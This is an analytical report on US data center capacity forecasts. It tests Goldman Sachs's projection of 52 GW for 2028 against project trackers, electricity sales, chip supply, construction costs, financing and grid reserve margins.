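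According to Latitude Media, the developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, which few of its competitors do. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW QTS had announced since January 2024 was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. Sightline had found only nine cancellations, so most projects that missed their dates were delayed rather than cancelled. Delays were worst among smaller and newer developers.

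The 64% on-time share for 2025, calculated from Sightline's figures, is approximate because Wang describes the 26% that ran late as a share of capacity, while Latitude Media describes it as a share of projects.

### The largest AI campuses

Epoch AI studies far fewer sites in more detail. Its researchers estimate capacity by identifying the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and working out how much heat the equipment can remove, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. They then check the result against permits and company statements.

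Late in 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW during 2026: Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic; xAI's Colossus 2; Microsoft's Fayetteville campus; Meta's Prometheus; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Together, their capacity would equal more than a tenth of the US total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that campuses took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction began.

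Stargate's Abilene campus is opening in stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated its capacity at 0.6 GW in mid-April and expected it to reach 1 GW three months later. The project's other six US sites were still under construction, so less than 7% of the more than 9 GW planned by 2029 was in use. Many of the largest AI projects will also add most of their planned capacity from 2027 onward. This is one reason to expect a steep rise in annual additions, but delays at a few campuses could reduce one year's total by several gigawatts.

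### What counts as a gigawatt

Trackers disagree partly because they define capacity differently. Some count only the power available to the computers, known as IT capacity. Others count the power for the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI finds that this total is typically about 1.3 times IT capacity. The Denton campus has 262 MW of IT capacity, so a tracker that counts whole facilities would list it at about 340 MW.

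In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) of the research firm BloombergNEF counted just over 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide. Multiplying by 1.3 gives about 30 GW, still only half of Cleanview's figure for the United States. The rest of the gap must come from differences in which sites each firm included and when it counted them.

Estimates of operating capacity also vary. S&P Global counted 62.2 GW in the United States in March 2026, while Goldman's figures imply about 48 GW for the same month. Adding Goldman's growth to S&P Global's total would overstate US capacity by about 14 GW.

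| Source | Date | In operation (GW) | Under construction (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | End of March 2026 | about 48* | – |
| S&P Global | March 2026 | 62 | – |
| The Business Times, from Goldman's November note | Autumn 2026 | about 60* | – |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | 65 | 58 |
| Rystad Energy, for 2027–28 only | November 2026 | – | about 54* |

An asterisk marks our own calculations. All the figures in the table are for the United States.

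Planned projects add up to much more capacity than any of these counts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 331 GW in the US pipeline in the first quarter of 2026, according to DCNN's *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026). Just over half of the projects had passed the permitting stage, but they were mostly the smaller ones and made up only 32% of the capacity, about 106 GW. Goldman expects developers to open about 94 GW from April 2026 through the end of 2028. To do that, they would have to complete nearly 90% of the 106 GW that had passed permitting, or get many more projects through permitting by early 2027.

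### What the electricity figures show

If developers have opened this much capacity, data centers should be using more electricity. Every national figure for their use is an estimate, though, because nobody meters US data centers as a group. Utilities report their sales by type of customer, and most data centers fall into the commercial category along with shops, offices and hospitals.

The federal government has only begun to collect the missing data. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and asked each to report on at least one data center. The agency said in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that it planned a mandatory national survey after the pilots, which were due to end by 30 September.

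For now, commercial electricity sales are the best available check. They rose by 2.9% in 2025, or about 42 TWh, and should rise by 3.7% in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), which reports the EIA's October forecasts. The November forecast reported by CNA shows commercial use growing by 54 TWh, from 1,503 TWh in 2025 to 1,557 TWh in 2026. Commercial customers would use more electricity than households that year.

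Data centers could account for nearly all of the 2025 increase in US commercial electricity sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that data centers were responsible for about half of the growth in US electricity demand that year, according to MarketScale's *Data centers drove half of U.S. electricity demand growth in 2025*. Total demand grew by 2%, or about 83 TWh, so data centers added about 41 TWh, almost as much as the whole rise in commercial sales.

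Goldman's analysts attribute "more than one third" of the growth in electricity use in 2026 to data centers. It would be odd if the share had really fallen, because developers opened far more capacity in 2026. The EIA expects total use to rise by 90 TWh, and a third of that is 30 TWh, less than data centers added in 2025.

Weather may explain some of the difference. Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026) notes that the EIA attributes the 2026 increase to commercial demand and a hot summer. Households account for 27 TWh of the 90 TWh increase, and the EIA expects their use to fall in 2027, when it assumes a milder summer. More air conditioning raises total growth and so reduces the data centers' share of it. But cold weather also added to demand in early 2025, so weather can explain only part of the difference.

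The two estimates also cover different periods, since the IEA compared full years while Goldman's figure covers 2026 to date and may measure growth from the start of the year. "More than one third" is a minimum, so the true share could be 45%. The published reports do not give Goldman's calculation, so the shares can't show whether data centers became more or less important between the two years.

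A similar difference in method explains why Goldman's October forecast for growth in data center demand in 2026, 12 GW, is higher than the EIA's figure for the entire country, 90 TWh, or an average of 10 GW. Goldman's figures seem to describe the end of each year, so a data center that opens in December adds its full demand to them but almost nothing to the EIA's annual total.

### Do data centers use 70% of their capacity?

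We can roughly test Goldman's assumed 70% utilization rate by comparing the growth in average data center capacity with the growth in commercial electricity use. From Goldman's additions, we estimate that average US data center capacity was about 7.5 GW higher in 2025 than in 2024. Commercial electricity use rose by 42 TWh, or an average of 4.8 GW. If data centers caused all of that increase, they used about 65% of the added capacity, close to Goldman's 70%.

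The test gives a lower result for 2026. Average data center capacity should be 12 to 13 GW higher than in 2025. At 70% utilization, the added capacity would use roughly 75 to 80 TWh, but the EIA expects electricity use by all commercial customers to rise by only 54 TWh. If data centers accounted for that entire increase, utilization of the added capacity would be only about 50%. If they accounted for 30 TWh, a third of the expected growth in total US electricity use, it would be little more than 25%.

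Some of the missing electricity may never appear in utilities' sales. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four data centers, with a combined capacity of 2 GW, that developers had built with on-site generation over 18 months. The largest power plants are xAI's near Memphis, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW. At 70% utilization, 2 GW would use about 12 TWh a year, which would fill at most about half of the gap. Other commercial customers may also have cut their use, which would offset some of the data centers' growth in the sales figures.

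The most likely explanation for the rest is that new data centers take time to fill, as the metered sites in Texas did. The cause is not a lack of customers, since Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported a vacancy rate of only 1.4% in the main US markets for leased data centers in the first half of 2026. Customers had taken almost all the space but still needed to install their machines and start using them.

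This effect is harder to see in national averages because they include older capacity. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US data center use at 366 TWh in 2025, an average of about 42 GW and well above Goldman's 31 GW. That average is 67% of the capacity S&P Global counts. The 67% may not be independent support for Goldman's rate, because S&P Global's analysts may have calculated electricity use from capacity, in which case it is just the rate they assumed.

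Estimates of the total vary too widely to settle the matter. The EIA estimates that servers used about 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or roughly 105 TWh. Adding 30% for cooling and other equipment gives an average of about 16 GW, half of Goldman's figure and well under half of S&P Global's.

For the 2028 forecast, how quickly new data centers fill matters more than the average for all data centers. If the new ones used 50% of their capacity in the first full year, as commercial sales suggest for 2026, the 52 GW would add 26 GW of power demand that year instead of 36 GW. The other 10 GW would come only as companies installed more computers.

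## Other forecasts and why they differ

Most forecasters expect US data centers in 2030 to be two and a half to three times their 2025 size. Goldman Sachs's commodity analysts expect slightly more growth than that by 2028. Their figures imply that capacity will grow 3.1-fold, from 46 GW at the end of 2025 to about 142 GW at the end of 2028.

Published forecasts for 2030 range from 95 GW to 183 GW, mostly because forecasters measure different things and start from different estimates of today's capacity.

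### Server and chip shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates data center electricity use for the Department of Energy. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) calculate how many machines are in use from the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship each year, assuming that an AI server runs for five years. They multiply that number by the average power each machine draws, then add the power used by storage, networking and cooling. The estimate leaves out cryptocurrency mining.

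Their central forecast is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Combining all the lowest assumptions gives 521 TWh in 2030, and combining all the highest gives 843 TWh.

Much depends on how hard the servers work. The laboratory assumes that servers training AI models are busy 80% of the time. For servers answering users' requests, the figure reaches only 20% by 2030, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, the most it can draw. If a busy server draws its full rated power, which is our simplification, the averages are:

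- Training: 80% × 100% + 20% × 20% = 84% of rated power
- Answering requests: 20% × 100% + 80% × 20% = 36% of rated power

In this model, answering requests accounts for about 80% of AI servers' power by 2030, so the lower average matters most, but it is poorly measured. Some industry experts told the laboratory that idle servers might draw 50% of rated power, while a chip company's hardware architect supported 20%. With the same number of servers, raising both the idle power and the share of time servers are busy to 30% increases the 2030 forecast to 782 TWh.

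Chip shipments are a useful check on construction schedules because a developer can announce a campus without buying any chips. But buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead, and Smith and colleagues used data available in November 2025, so their figure for 2028 is based on market analysts' projections rather than orders. They also assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's, go to the United States, which probably makes their forecast too high.

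The laboratory and Goldman nearly agree about the recent past. The laboratory's growth rates imply 234 TWh in 2025, an average of 27 GW. Goldman's average capacity for that year, at 70% utilization, gives about 29 GW. The laboratory forecast 29% growth for 2026, almost exactly what Goldman had observed by the autumn.

The forecasts diverge after that. The laboratory's 464 TWh for 2028 equals an average of 53 GW, while Goldman's figures imply an average of about 81 GW that year. Differences in definition can't explain why the gap grows from 2 GW to 28 GW.

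### Project lists

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 forecast that, like Goldman's, relies on announced projects. BloombergNEF expects US capacity to reach 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Its growth multiples imply about 47 GW in 2025, almost the same starting point as Goldman's, but it expects additions of only about 14 GW a year through 2030.

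Goldman applies a single on-time rate to all the capacity scheduled for a given period, while BloombergNEF looks at how long different developers take from the start of planning to opening. The four largest hyperscalers take 5.3 years and other developers take 8.4 years, with most of the difference arising before construction starts. A campus that one of the slower developers began planning in 2026 would therefore open in about 2034. If the developer had scheduled it for 2028, Goldman would count about half of its capacity in that year.

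Most of the capacity developers have recently added to the pipeline belongs to this slower group. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52 come from companies that have never built a data center, and those projects total 87 GW. The analysts also limit their forecast to what they think the energy supply can support.

As an upper bound, they calculated that chip sales would require 207 GW of new US capacity between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else held construction back. That is 63 GW more than their main forecast and averages about 21 GW a year. Goldman Sachs's 52 GW for 2028 would be about two and a half times that average, though the upper bound covers only AI servers and one year could be well above the average.

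Rystad Energy's forecast is much closer to Goldman's. Rystad expects 72 GW from the 2027 and 2028 plans, while Goldman forecasts 78 GW for the same two years.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, builds low, medium and high scenarios from state-level records of operating, unfinished and announced data centers. In its *Powering Intelligence 2026*, data centers use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Smith and colleagues put the 2030 range at roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

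### Market data and the 64.4 GW figure

451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates the power that utilities supply to data centers run by hyperscalers, leased data centers, and cryptocurrency mines. Its April forecast puts this at 64.4 GW in 2025 and 183.2 GW in 2030, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). Goldman puts 2025 demand at 31 GW, less than half of 451 Research's figure.

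Part of the gap exists because the 64.4 GW is closer to a measure of capacity than of average use. S&P Global Energy reports that 451 Research estimates electricity use in 2025 at 366 TWh, an average of only 42 GW. Comparing the 64.4 GW with Goldman's capacity figure of 44 to 46 GW is fairer, and narrows the 33 GW gap by 13 to 15 GW.

Cryptocurrency mining probably accounts for several gigawatts more of the difference. 451 Research's growth rate for Texas implies about 9.9 GW there in 2025, and the previous edition listed mines and leased data centers as the main users. A separate S&P Global outlook (2026) puts data center demand in ERCOT at 2.2 GW in 2025, 4 GW in 2026 and possibly 8 GW by 2030. At 70% utilization, 2.2 GW of demand requires about 3 GW of capacity. Much of the remaining capacity, nearly 7 GW in Texas alone, is probably mining.

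A gap of another 11 to 13 GW remains nationwide. 451 Research's count leaves out on-site generation, and its September 2025 edition also left out most data centers owned by ordinary companies. Both omissions should make its total smaller than Goldman's, not larger. Most likely, 451 Research finds more existing capacity than Aterio does, or assigns more power to the same buildings.

The same series is probably the source of a 108 GW forecast sometimes credited to Goldman Sachs. S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025) reports that 451 Research, in its September 2025 edition, forecast that US data centers would need 108 GW of grid power in 2028. That is total national demand, including cryptocurrency mines, so it isn't comparable with 52 GW of capacity added in one year. It matches none of Goldman's US forecasts, but Goldman's equity analysts use 451 Research's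 data, which could explain the mix-up.

The 108 GW figure is also out of date. 451 Research has since raised its 2030 forecast from 134.4 GW to 183.2 GW, and has presumably raised its 2028 forecast too.

### Utilities and grid operators

Utilities forecast peak demand to plan power plants and transmission lines. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. Its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) shows the national summer peak growing by 166 GW in five years, with data centers responsible for about 90 GW. The total was 24 GW in the 2022 forecast and 64 GW in the 2024 forecast.

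Grid Strategies itself thinks the 90 GW is too high. The consultancy's slides for NASEO, the National Association of State Energy Officials, compare that figure with estimates of 60 to 65 GW from chip shipments and scheduled projects. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’* gives duplicate requests as a likely reason for the gap. Utilities also assume that the new load will average 96% of its peak. John Wilson, a vice president at the consultancy, called this unrealistic because even AI data centers need downtime for maintenance.

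Such requests can disappear quickly, as many did in Ohio. State regulators there required large new data centers in the area served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, whether or not they use it. The utility's pipeline then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, which BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) cites as evidence that financial commitments remove weak projects. AEP Ohio's parent company had requests for 190 GW of new demand across its 11 states, but customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW for data centers.

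Utilities expect less growth than Goldman does, even though their forecasts are inflated. Goldman's 52 GW of new capacity in 2028 implies 36 GW of demand, which is 40% of the growth in data center demand that utilities expect over five years.

### Three forecasts inside Goldman Sachs

Goldman's equity analysts forecast data center demand from chip sales, data center infrastructure and 451 Research's data. Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025) explains that they also compare this demand with the supply of data center space. In their main scenario, occupancy peaks at about 93% in 2026. If AI earned less than companies hoped, occupancy would fall to around 80% by the end of the decade.

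In May 2026, Wei and colleagues on the commodity team compared their demand forecasts with the equity team's. Both teams started from 31 GW in 2025, and their 2026 forecasts were close, at 41 GW for the commodity team and 39 GW for the equity team. For 2027, the commodity team forecast 66 GW and the equity team 50 GW. The commodity team's October revision implies about 61 GW for 2027, which would narrow the gap from 16 GW to about 11 GW if the equity team's forecast has not changed.

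The commodity team's 66 GW was high, but the same comparison listed 67 GW from Boston Consulting Group. It also listed 42 GW from the consultancy McKinsey and about 30 to 55 GW from Lawrence Berkeley's earlier work.

A third team, which studies sustainability, forecast in a February report that US data center capacity would grow from 32 GW in 2025 to 95 GW in 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure* (2026). In May the commodity team expected about 95 GW by the end of 2027, so the two teams appear to differ by three years on when capacity will reach that level.

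The two teams' forecasts are probably closer than they appear, because the sustainability team starts from 32 GW, far below the commodity team's 44 to 46 GW. The lower figure may include only the power available to the computers, or it may measure something close to actual demand. Each team expects capacity to triple from its own starting point, the commodity team by the end of 2028 and the sustainability team by 2030, about two years later.

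Goldman's forecasts have also risen quickly. In 2025 the bank expected global data center power demand to grow 165% between 2023 and 2030, and it raised that to 175% in December. By March 2026 the figure was 220%, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Rising Hyperscaler Reinvestment Impacts the 6 Ps Driving Power Growth/Constraints* (2026). RCR Wireless' *Power demand by DCs to surge 165% by 2030* (2025) reported a Goldman forecast of 92 GW of capacity worldwide by 2027. A year later, Goldman's commodity team expected 90 GW in the United States alone.

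### The forecasts side by side

All figures in the table are in gigawatts for the United States. An asterisk marks our own calculation or inference, and a dash means the published accounts give no figure or detail.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | What it counts | Data source | Allowance for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman commodity team, capacity | 90 | about 142* | – | Year-end capacity, whether on grid or on-site power* | Aterio's project records | 50–60% on time in May |
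| Goldman commodity team, demand | about 61* | about 99* | – | Year-end demand, whether on grid or on-site power* | Aterio's records and a utilization rate | Same as for capacity |
| Goldman equity team | 50 | – | – | Demand | 451 Research data and chip analysis | – |
| Goldman sustainability team | – | – | 95 | Capacity, probably on a narrow measure* | AI server shipments, among others | – |
| Smith and colleagues | about 42* | 53* | 74* | Average demand from any power source*, without crypto mining | Server and chip shipments | None for grid or supply limits |
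| BloombergNEF | – | – | 118 | Capacity, including sites with on-site generation | Project list | Development times and energy limits |
| 451 Research, from S&P Global | – | 108 (2025 edition) | 183 | Grid power, including crypto mining but not on-site generation | Market data | – |
| EPRI | – | – | 45–91* | Average demand | State-level project records | Low, medium and high scenarios |
| Utilities, from Grid Strategies | – | – | 90 more than in 2025 | Growth in peak grid demand | Utility and grid operator forecasts | Too little, according to Grid Strategies |

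The IEA has one of the lowest forecasts, with US data centers using 426 TWh in 2030, an average of 49 GW. Moody's Ratings still used it in September 2026 to estimate how many power plants the country would need, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*. But the number closely matches an IEA projection from early 2025, so it probably leaves out most of the recent growth in data center plans.

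### The outlook to 2035

BloombergNEF expects US data center capacity to reach 194 GW in 2035, with hyperscalers holding 57 GW and other developers 138 GW (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding). Goldman's gas outlook assumes additions of 28 GW a year from 2027 through 2035, or 252 GW in all. The forecasts differ by more than the 58 GW gap between these totals, because only BloombergNEF's total includes capacity built before 2027.

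Adding the 252 GW to the 64 GW that Goldman expects at the end of 2026 gives 316 GW in 2035. Reaching BloombergNEF's total from the same 64 GW would take about 130 GW of additions, or 14 GW a year. So even the assumption that Goldman's analysts now consider low for 2028 is twice BloombergNEF's average pace.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Growth rates give a fairer comparison than totals, because each forecaster's definition affects its starting point as well as its forecast. We applied four forecasters' growth from 2025 to 2030 to Goldman's 46 GW at the end of 2025:

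- BloombergNEF: 2.5 times, or about 115 GW in 2030
- Lawrence Berkeley: 2.8 times, or about 127 GW
- 451 Research: 2.8 times, or about 131 GW
- Goldman's sustainability team: 3.0 times, or about 137 GW

On their own measures, the same forecasters range from 95 GW to 183 GW for 2030, a spread of 88 GW. (The Lawrence Berkeley figure uses its estimate of 148 GW of grid connections, which assumes that data centers use half of what they request.) Using a common starting point reduces the spread to 22 GW, so about three-quarters of the disagreement comes from different definitions and different estimates of what already exists. The calculation is rough, since cryptocurrency mines, for example, may grow more slowly than AI data centers. It also uses central forecasts, and EPRI's scenarios show wide uncertainty around them.

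The forecast from Goldman's commodity team is still an outlier after this adjustment. Its figure of 142 GW for the end of 2028 is higher than all four adjusted figures for 2030. If capacity grew at a steady rate from 46 GW to those figures, developers would add 13 to 17 GW in 2028, a quarter to a third of Goldman's 52 GW.

Growth in 2026 is already faster than those steady rates, which favors Goldman's forecast. Other forecasters have also been moving toward it. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 451 Research raised its 2030 forecast by 56%, from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW. BloombergNEF raised its own by 52% in about seven months, and EPRI's new range is 60% higher than its last one.

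These increases partly share a cause, which weakens them as support for Goldman's forecast. BloombergNEF raised its forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December, and Goldman's forecast depends on the same wave of announcements. If too many of those projects are speculative, all the forecasts that use project lists will be too high. Lawrence Berkeley's method avoids that problem, but its chip data are a year old.

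Rystad Energy's forecast comes closest to supporting Goldman's 52 GW. Rystad expects 72 GW to come from developers' plans for 2027 and 2028. If all of it opened on time, and 26 GW of it opened in 2027 as Goldman forecasts, 46 GW would open in 2028. But Rystad expects nearly a third of the 72 GW to miss its planned year, which could reduce the 2028 figure to as little as 23 GW.

Goldman's 52 GW looks more extreme when compared with global forecasts. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA counts 120 GW of data center capacity worldwide and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Goldman expects the United States to add more than two-fifths of that amount in 2028 alone.

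## Chips, money and electricity supply: could 52 GW be built in a year?

At mid-2026 prices, 52 GW of data centers full of AI computers would cost about $2.4 trillion. They would need most of the AI chips that factories worldwide can make in 2028. They would also draw more than twice the dependable generating capacity that the US grid gains in a year.

### What a gigawatt costs

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the site would hold up to 3,557 racks (cabinets of computers) at about $9.1 million each. By our calculation, the racks would cost $32 billion, leaving $15 billion for the building, electrical and cooling equipment, and everything else.

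The broker Bernstein had a lower estimate of $35 billion per GW, reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein assumed an older generation of Nvidia chips, with each rack costing $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Nvidia's own figure at the time was $50–60 billion per GW, which Bernstein thought assumed more expensive future chips.

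In 2025, Goldman Sachs gave the example of a 250 MW AI data center that costs about $12 billion. 陳 reports in *120億美元建一座AI資料中心！* that the chips and other core equipment cost three to four times as much as the building.

| Estimate | Computers, per GW | Building and plant, per GW | Total per GW | Total for 52 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, 2026 | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion | $2.4 trillion |
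| Bernstein, 2025 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | $36–38 billion | $10–12 billion | $48 billion | $2.5 trillion |

We calculated the splits and the totals for 52 GW. Buildings and plant alone would cost $500–770 billion. The actual total would be somewhat less than $2.4 trillion because some of the 52 GW will hold ordinary servers, which cost less than AI racks.

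Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said that a customer pays $10–15 billion to use a gigawatt of computing for one year. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host put that price at $13 billion. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* uses Patel's figure as the cost of building a gigawatt, which other estimates put much higher.

### Who would pay, and when

Fortune's October 2026 figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. The 52 GW would cost more than three times that, but companies would not pay it all in 2028. Developers pay for land, buildings and power equipment a year or more before opening. Patel said that in 2025 companies had already spent part of the money for the 20 GW opening in America in 2026. Operators also buy some racks after opening, so the operator of a data center that opens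 in December 2028 could pay for many of its computers in 2029.

Large campuses also open in phases. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has a planned capacity of 5 GW, but Quartz (2026) reports that the first phase, of 2 GW, is due by 2030.

Goldman's equity strategists expect Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta to spend about $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*, a Greek account of their September report. Spending would rise by about 75%, while the commodity team expects annual capacity additions to rise by almost 190% over those two years.

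In 2026, the five companies are spending about $44 billion for each gigawatt that opens in the United States. At that ratio, $1.4 trillion would correspond to about 32 GW in 2028. Averaging each year's spending with the previous year's, to allow for payments made before capacity opens, gives about 39 GW. Both figures are rough because the five companies also build abroad and other companies build in the United States.

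For 52 GW to open, those other companies would have to pay for a larger share than they do now, and Patel expects some of them to. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dylan Patel* (August 2026), he named SpaceX as a big new builder for 2027 and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to build their own capacity. He expected worldwide capital spending on AI to exceed $2 trillion in 2028. Stock Alarm's summary of the interview puts the total at $3–4 trillion once buildings and energy are included. If he is right, spending $2.4 trillion on American data centers is possible, though that would be well over half of the worldwide total.

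### What the $125 billion forecast covers

In November 2026, Goldman also forecast $125 billion of US data center construction spending in 2028, a twentieth of the $2.4 trillion. The two figures differ in scope because the $125 billion covers building costs but not the computers, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs CEO Says AI Investment Demand Held Firm Amid Market Swings* (2026).

It probably leaves out much of the electrical and cooling equipment too. The same forecast has $80 billion for 2026, when Goldman expects 18 GW to open. That is $4.4 billion per gigawatt, less than half the lowest estimate in the table for building and plant.

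The growth rates of spending and capacity are harder to reconcile. Goldman expects construction spending of $100 billion in 2027 and $125 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure would be 56% higher than in 2026, while annual capacity additions would nearly triple. Spending per gigawatt opened would fall from $4.4 billion to $2.4 billion. Denser buildings could explain part of that, but a drop of almost half in two years seems too large.

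At the 2026 ratio, $125 billion would pay for about 28 GW. If developers instead spend the money a year before opening, $80 billion pays for the 26 GW due in 2027. At that ratio, the $100 billion forecast for 2027 would pay for about 33 GW in 2028. The lower result happens to match the 28 GW a year in Goldman's existing gas outlook. Goldman's construction forecast is therefore consistent with strong data center growth in 2028, but probably not with 52 GW.

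### Falling shares and tighter credit

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, according to The Next Web. Investors had already become more cautious by September, when the average AI infrastructure company traded at about 22 times its expected earnings, down from 32 times in April. At the lower valuation, a company with the same expected earnings raises about 30% less by issuing the same number of shares.

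Goldman's strategists found that the largest companies' capital spending now exceeds the cash their operations generate, so they have to borrow or issue shares. Stock Alarm puts AI capital spending from 2024 through 2029 at $11 trillion, with $5 trillion of it from credit. If credit covered the same share of the 52 GW, companies would need to borrow about $1.1 trillion.

The 26 GW that developers have not started, half of the 2028 capacity, is the most at risk. It would cost about $1.2 trillion at Foxconn's price, and developers can have spent little of that so far. At the usual pace of construction, most of these projects need financing by the first half of 2027 to open in 2028.

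Many of the borrowers have little experience. BloombergNEF compared the 100 largest US projects with the largest project each developer had completed before. The typical new project was about twice as large in early 2015 and nearly nine times as large by late 2025, so lenders have much less evidence that the developer can finish it.

By a rough calculation, a data center owner needs about $11 billion a year per GW before paying for staff and maintenance. Epoch AI converts the cost of servers and buildings into annual payments that include the cost of capital. Applying its factors to Foxconn's prices gives about $9.7 billion a year for 1 GW, and Foxconn's estimate for electricity adds $1.3 billion. An owner who charges $15 billion a year for that capacity can therefore absorb higher interest rates, but one who charges $10 billion already loses money.

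Some customers can pay the higher price. Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 billion per gigawatt. But he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40–50% of the computing capacity added in 2027, which means much of the borrowing depends on two companies continuing to grow. Goldman's strategists calculated that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the largest companies to earn satisfactory returns. By comparison, the world software market was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2026.

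The fall in shares has changed forecasts only slightly so far. Morgan Stanley called the fall excessive and expected the major cloud companies to largely keep their spending plans, according to EconoTimes, though it did expect about 5 GW of US capacity to move to 2029. Goldman's economists forecast in November that annualized spending on AI hardware and intellectual property would pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. The forecast came amid worries that higher borrowing costs could slow this spending, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, said markets could support the investment but that financing costs can affect the size of individual projects.

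### Are there enough chips?

Patel expected the world to add 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. When the host asked why the 2028 figure was only 80 GW, Patel called 80 GW the upper bound.

The United States gets about two-thirds of the total. Patel's 20 GW for America in 2026 is 67% of his world figure, and the US share through 2033 is 64% in BloombergNEF's chip scenario. We calculate that at those shares, 70 GW worldwide would supply 45–47 GW of American data centers, and 80 GW would supply 51–53 GW. Chip supply does not rule out Goldman's forecast, since some of the 52 GW will hold ordinary servers. But there would be few chips to spare, and some new ones will go into buildings that opened before 2028.

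BloombergNEF's scenario shows much slower growth, with 325 GW of AI capacity added worldwide between 2023 and 2033. Patel's figures for just three years, 2026 through 2028, total 150 GW, almost half that amount.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three parts of the supply chain limit production: the most advanced silicon wafers, which manufacturers cut into processors; the high-bandwidth memory beside each processor; and the packaging that joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. On the podcast, the host recalled Patel's earlier estimate that 1 GW of Vera Rubin systems takes about 55,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At that rate, 52 GW would take about 2.9 million advanced wafers and 8.8 million memory wafers.

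TSMC is expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce reports that the company expects capacity for its newest chips to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. At that rate, capacity would grow 2.9-fold in two years, the same ratio as 52 GW to 18 GW. The match is only suggestive because phones and other products will use the same production lines.

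New chip factories can't be built in time for 2028. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said a plant takes two to three years to build and another year or two to reach full production. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* lists new plants due to begin volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan by 2028. Any extra chips for 2028 must come from plants like these, which TSMC had already planned.

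The podcast's host doubted that the limit could last when the profits are so large. He estimated that $6 billion invested in chip factories yields enough chips for another gigawatt every year, and that each gigawatt earns AI companies about $100 billion a year. Patel agreed that production would expand, but said the signal takes years to reach suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the chips. He did not expect the extra money to reach them in 2026, 2027 or 2028.

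### How much spare power the grid has

Grid operators need more power plants than they expect to use, in case some break down or demand is higher than forecast. The reserve margin is this surplus as a percentage of expected peak demand. US grids typically aim for at least 15%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). At 70% utilization, the 2028 data centers would draw 36 GW, which would require about 42 GW of generating capacity with a 15% margin.

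Most of the power capacity under construction in the US is solar, wind and batteries, which grid operators cannot count in full. In S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026), an analyst put the total under construction at over 90 GW and expected a record year for new capacity. But a solar farm produces nothing after sunset, when demand is still high, and a four-hour battery is of little help in a six-hour shortage. Each additional solar farm also helps less in a shortage than the one before because they all produce power at the same hours.

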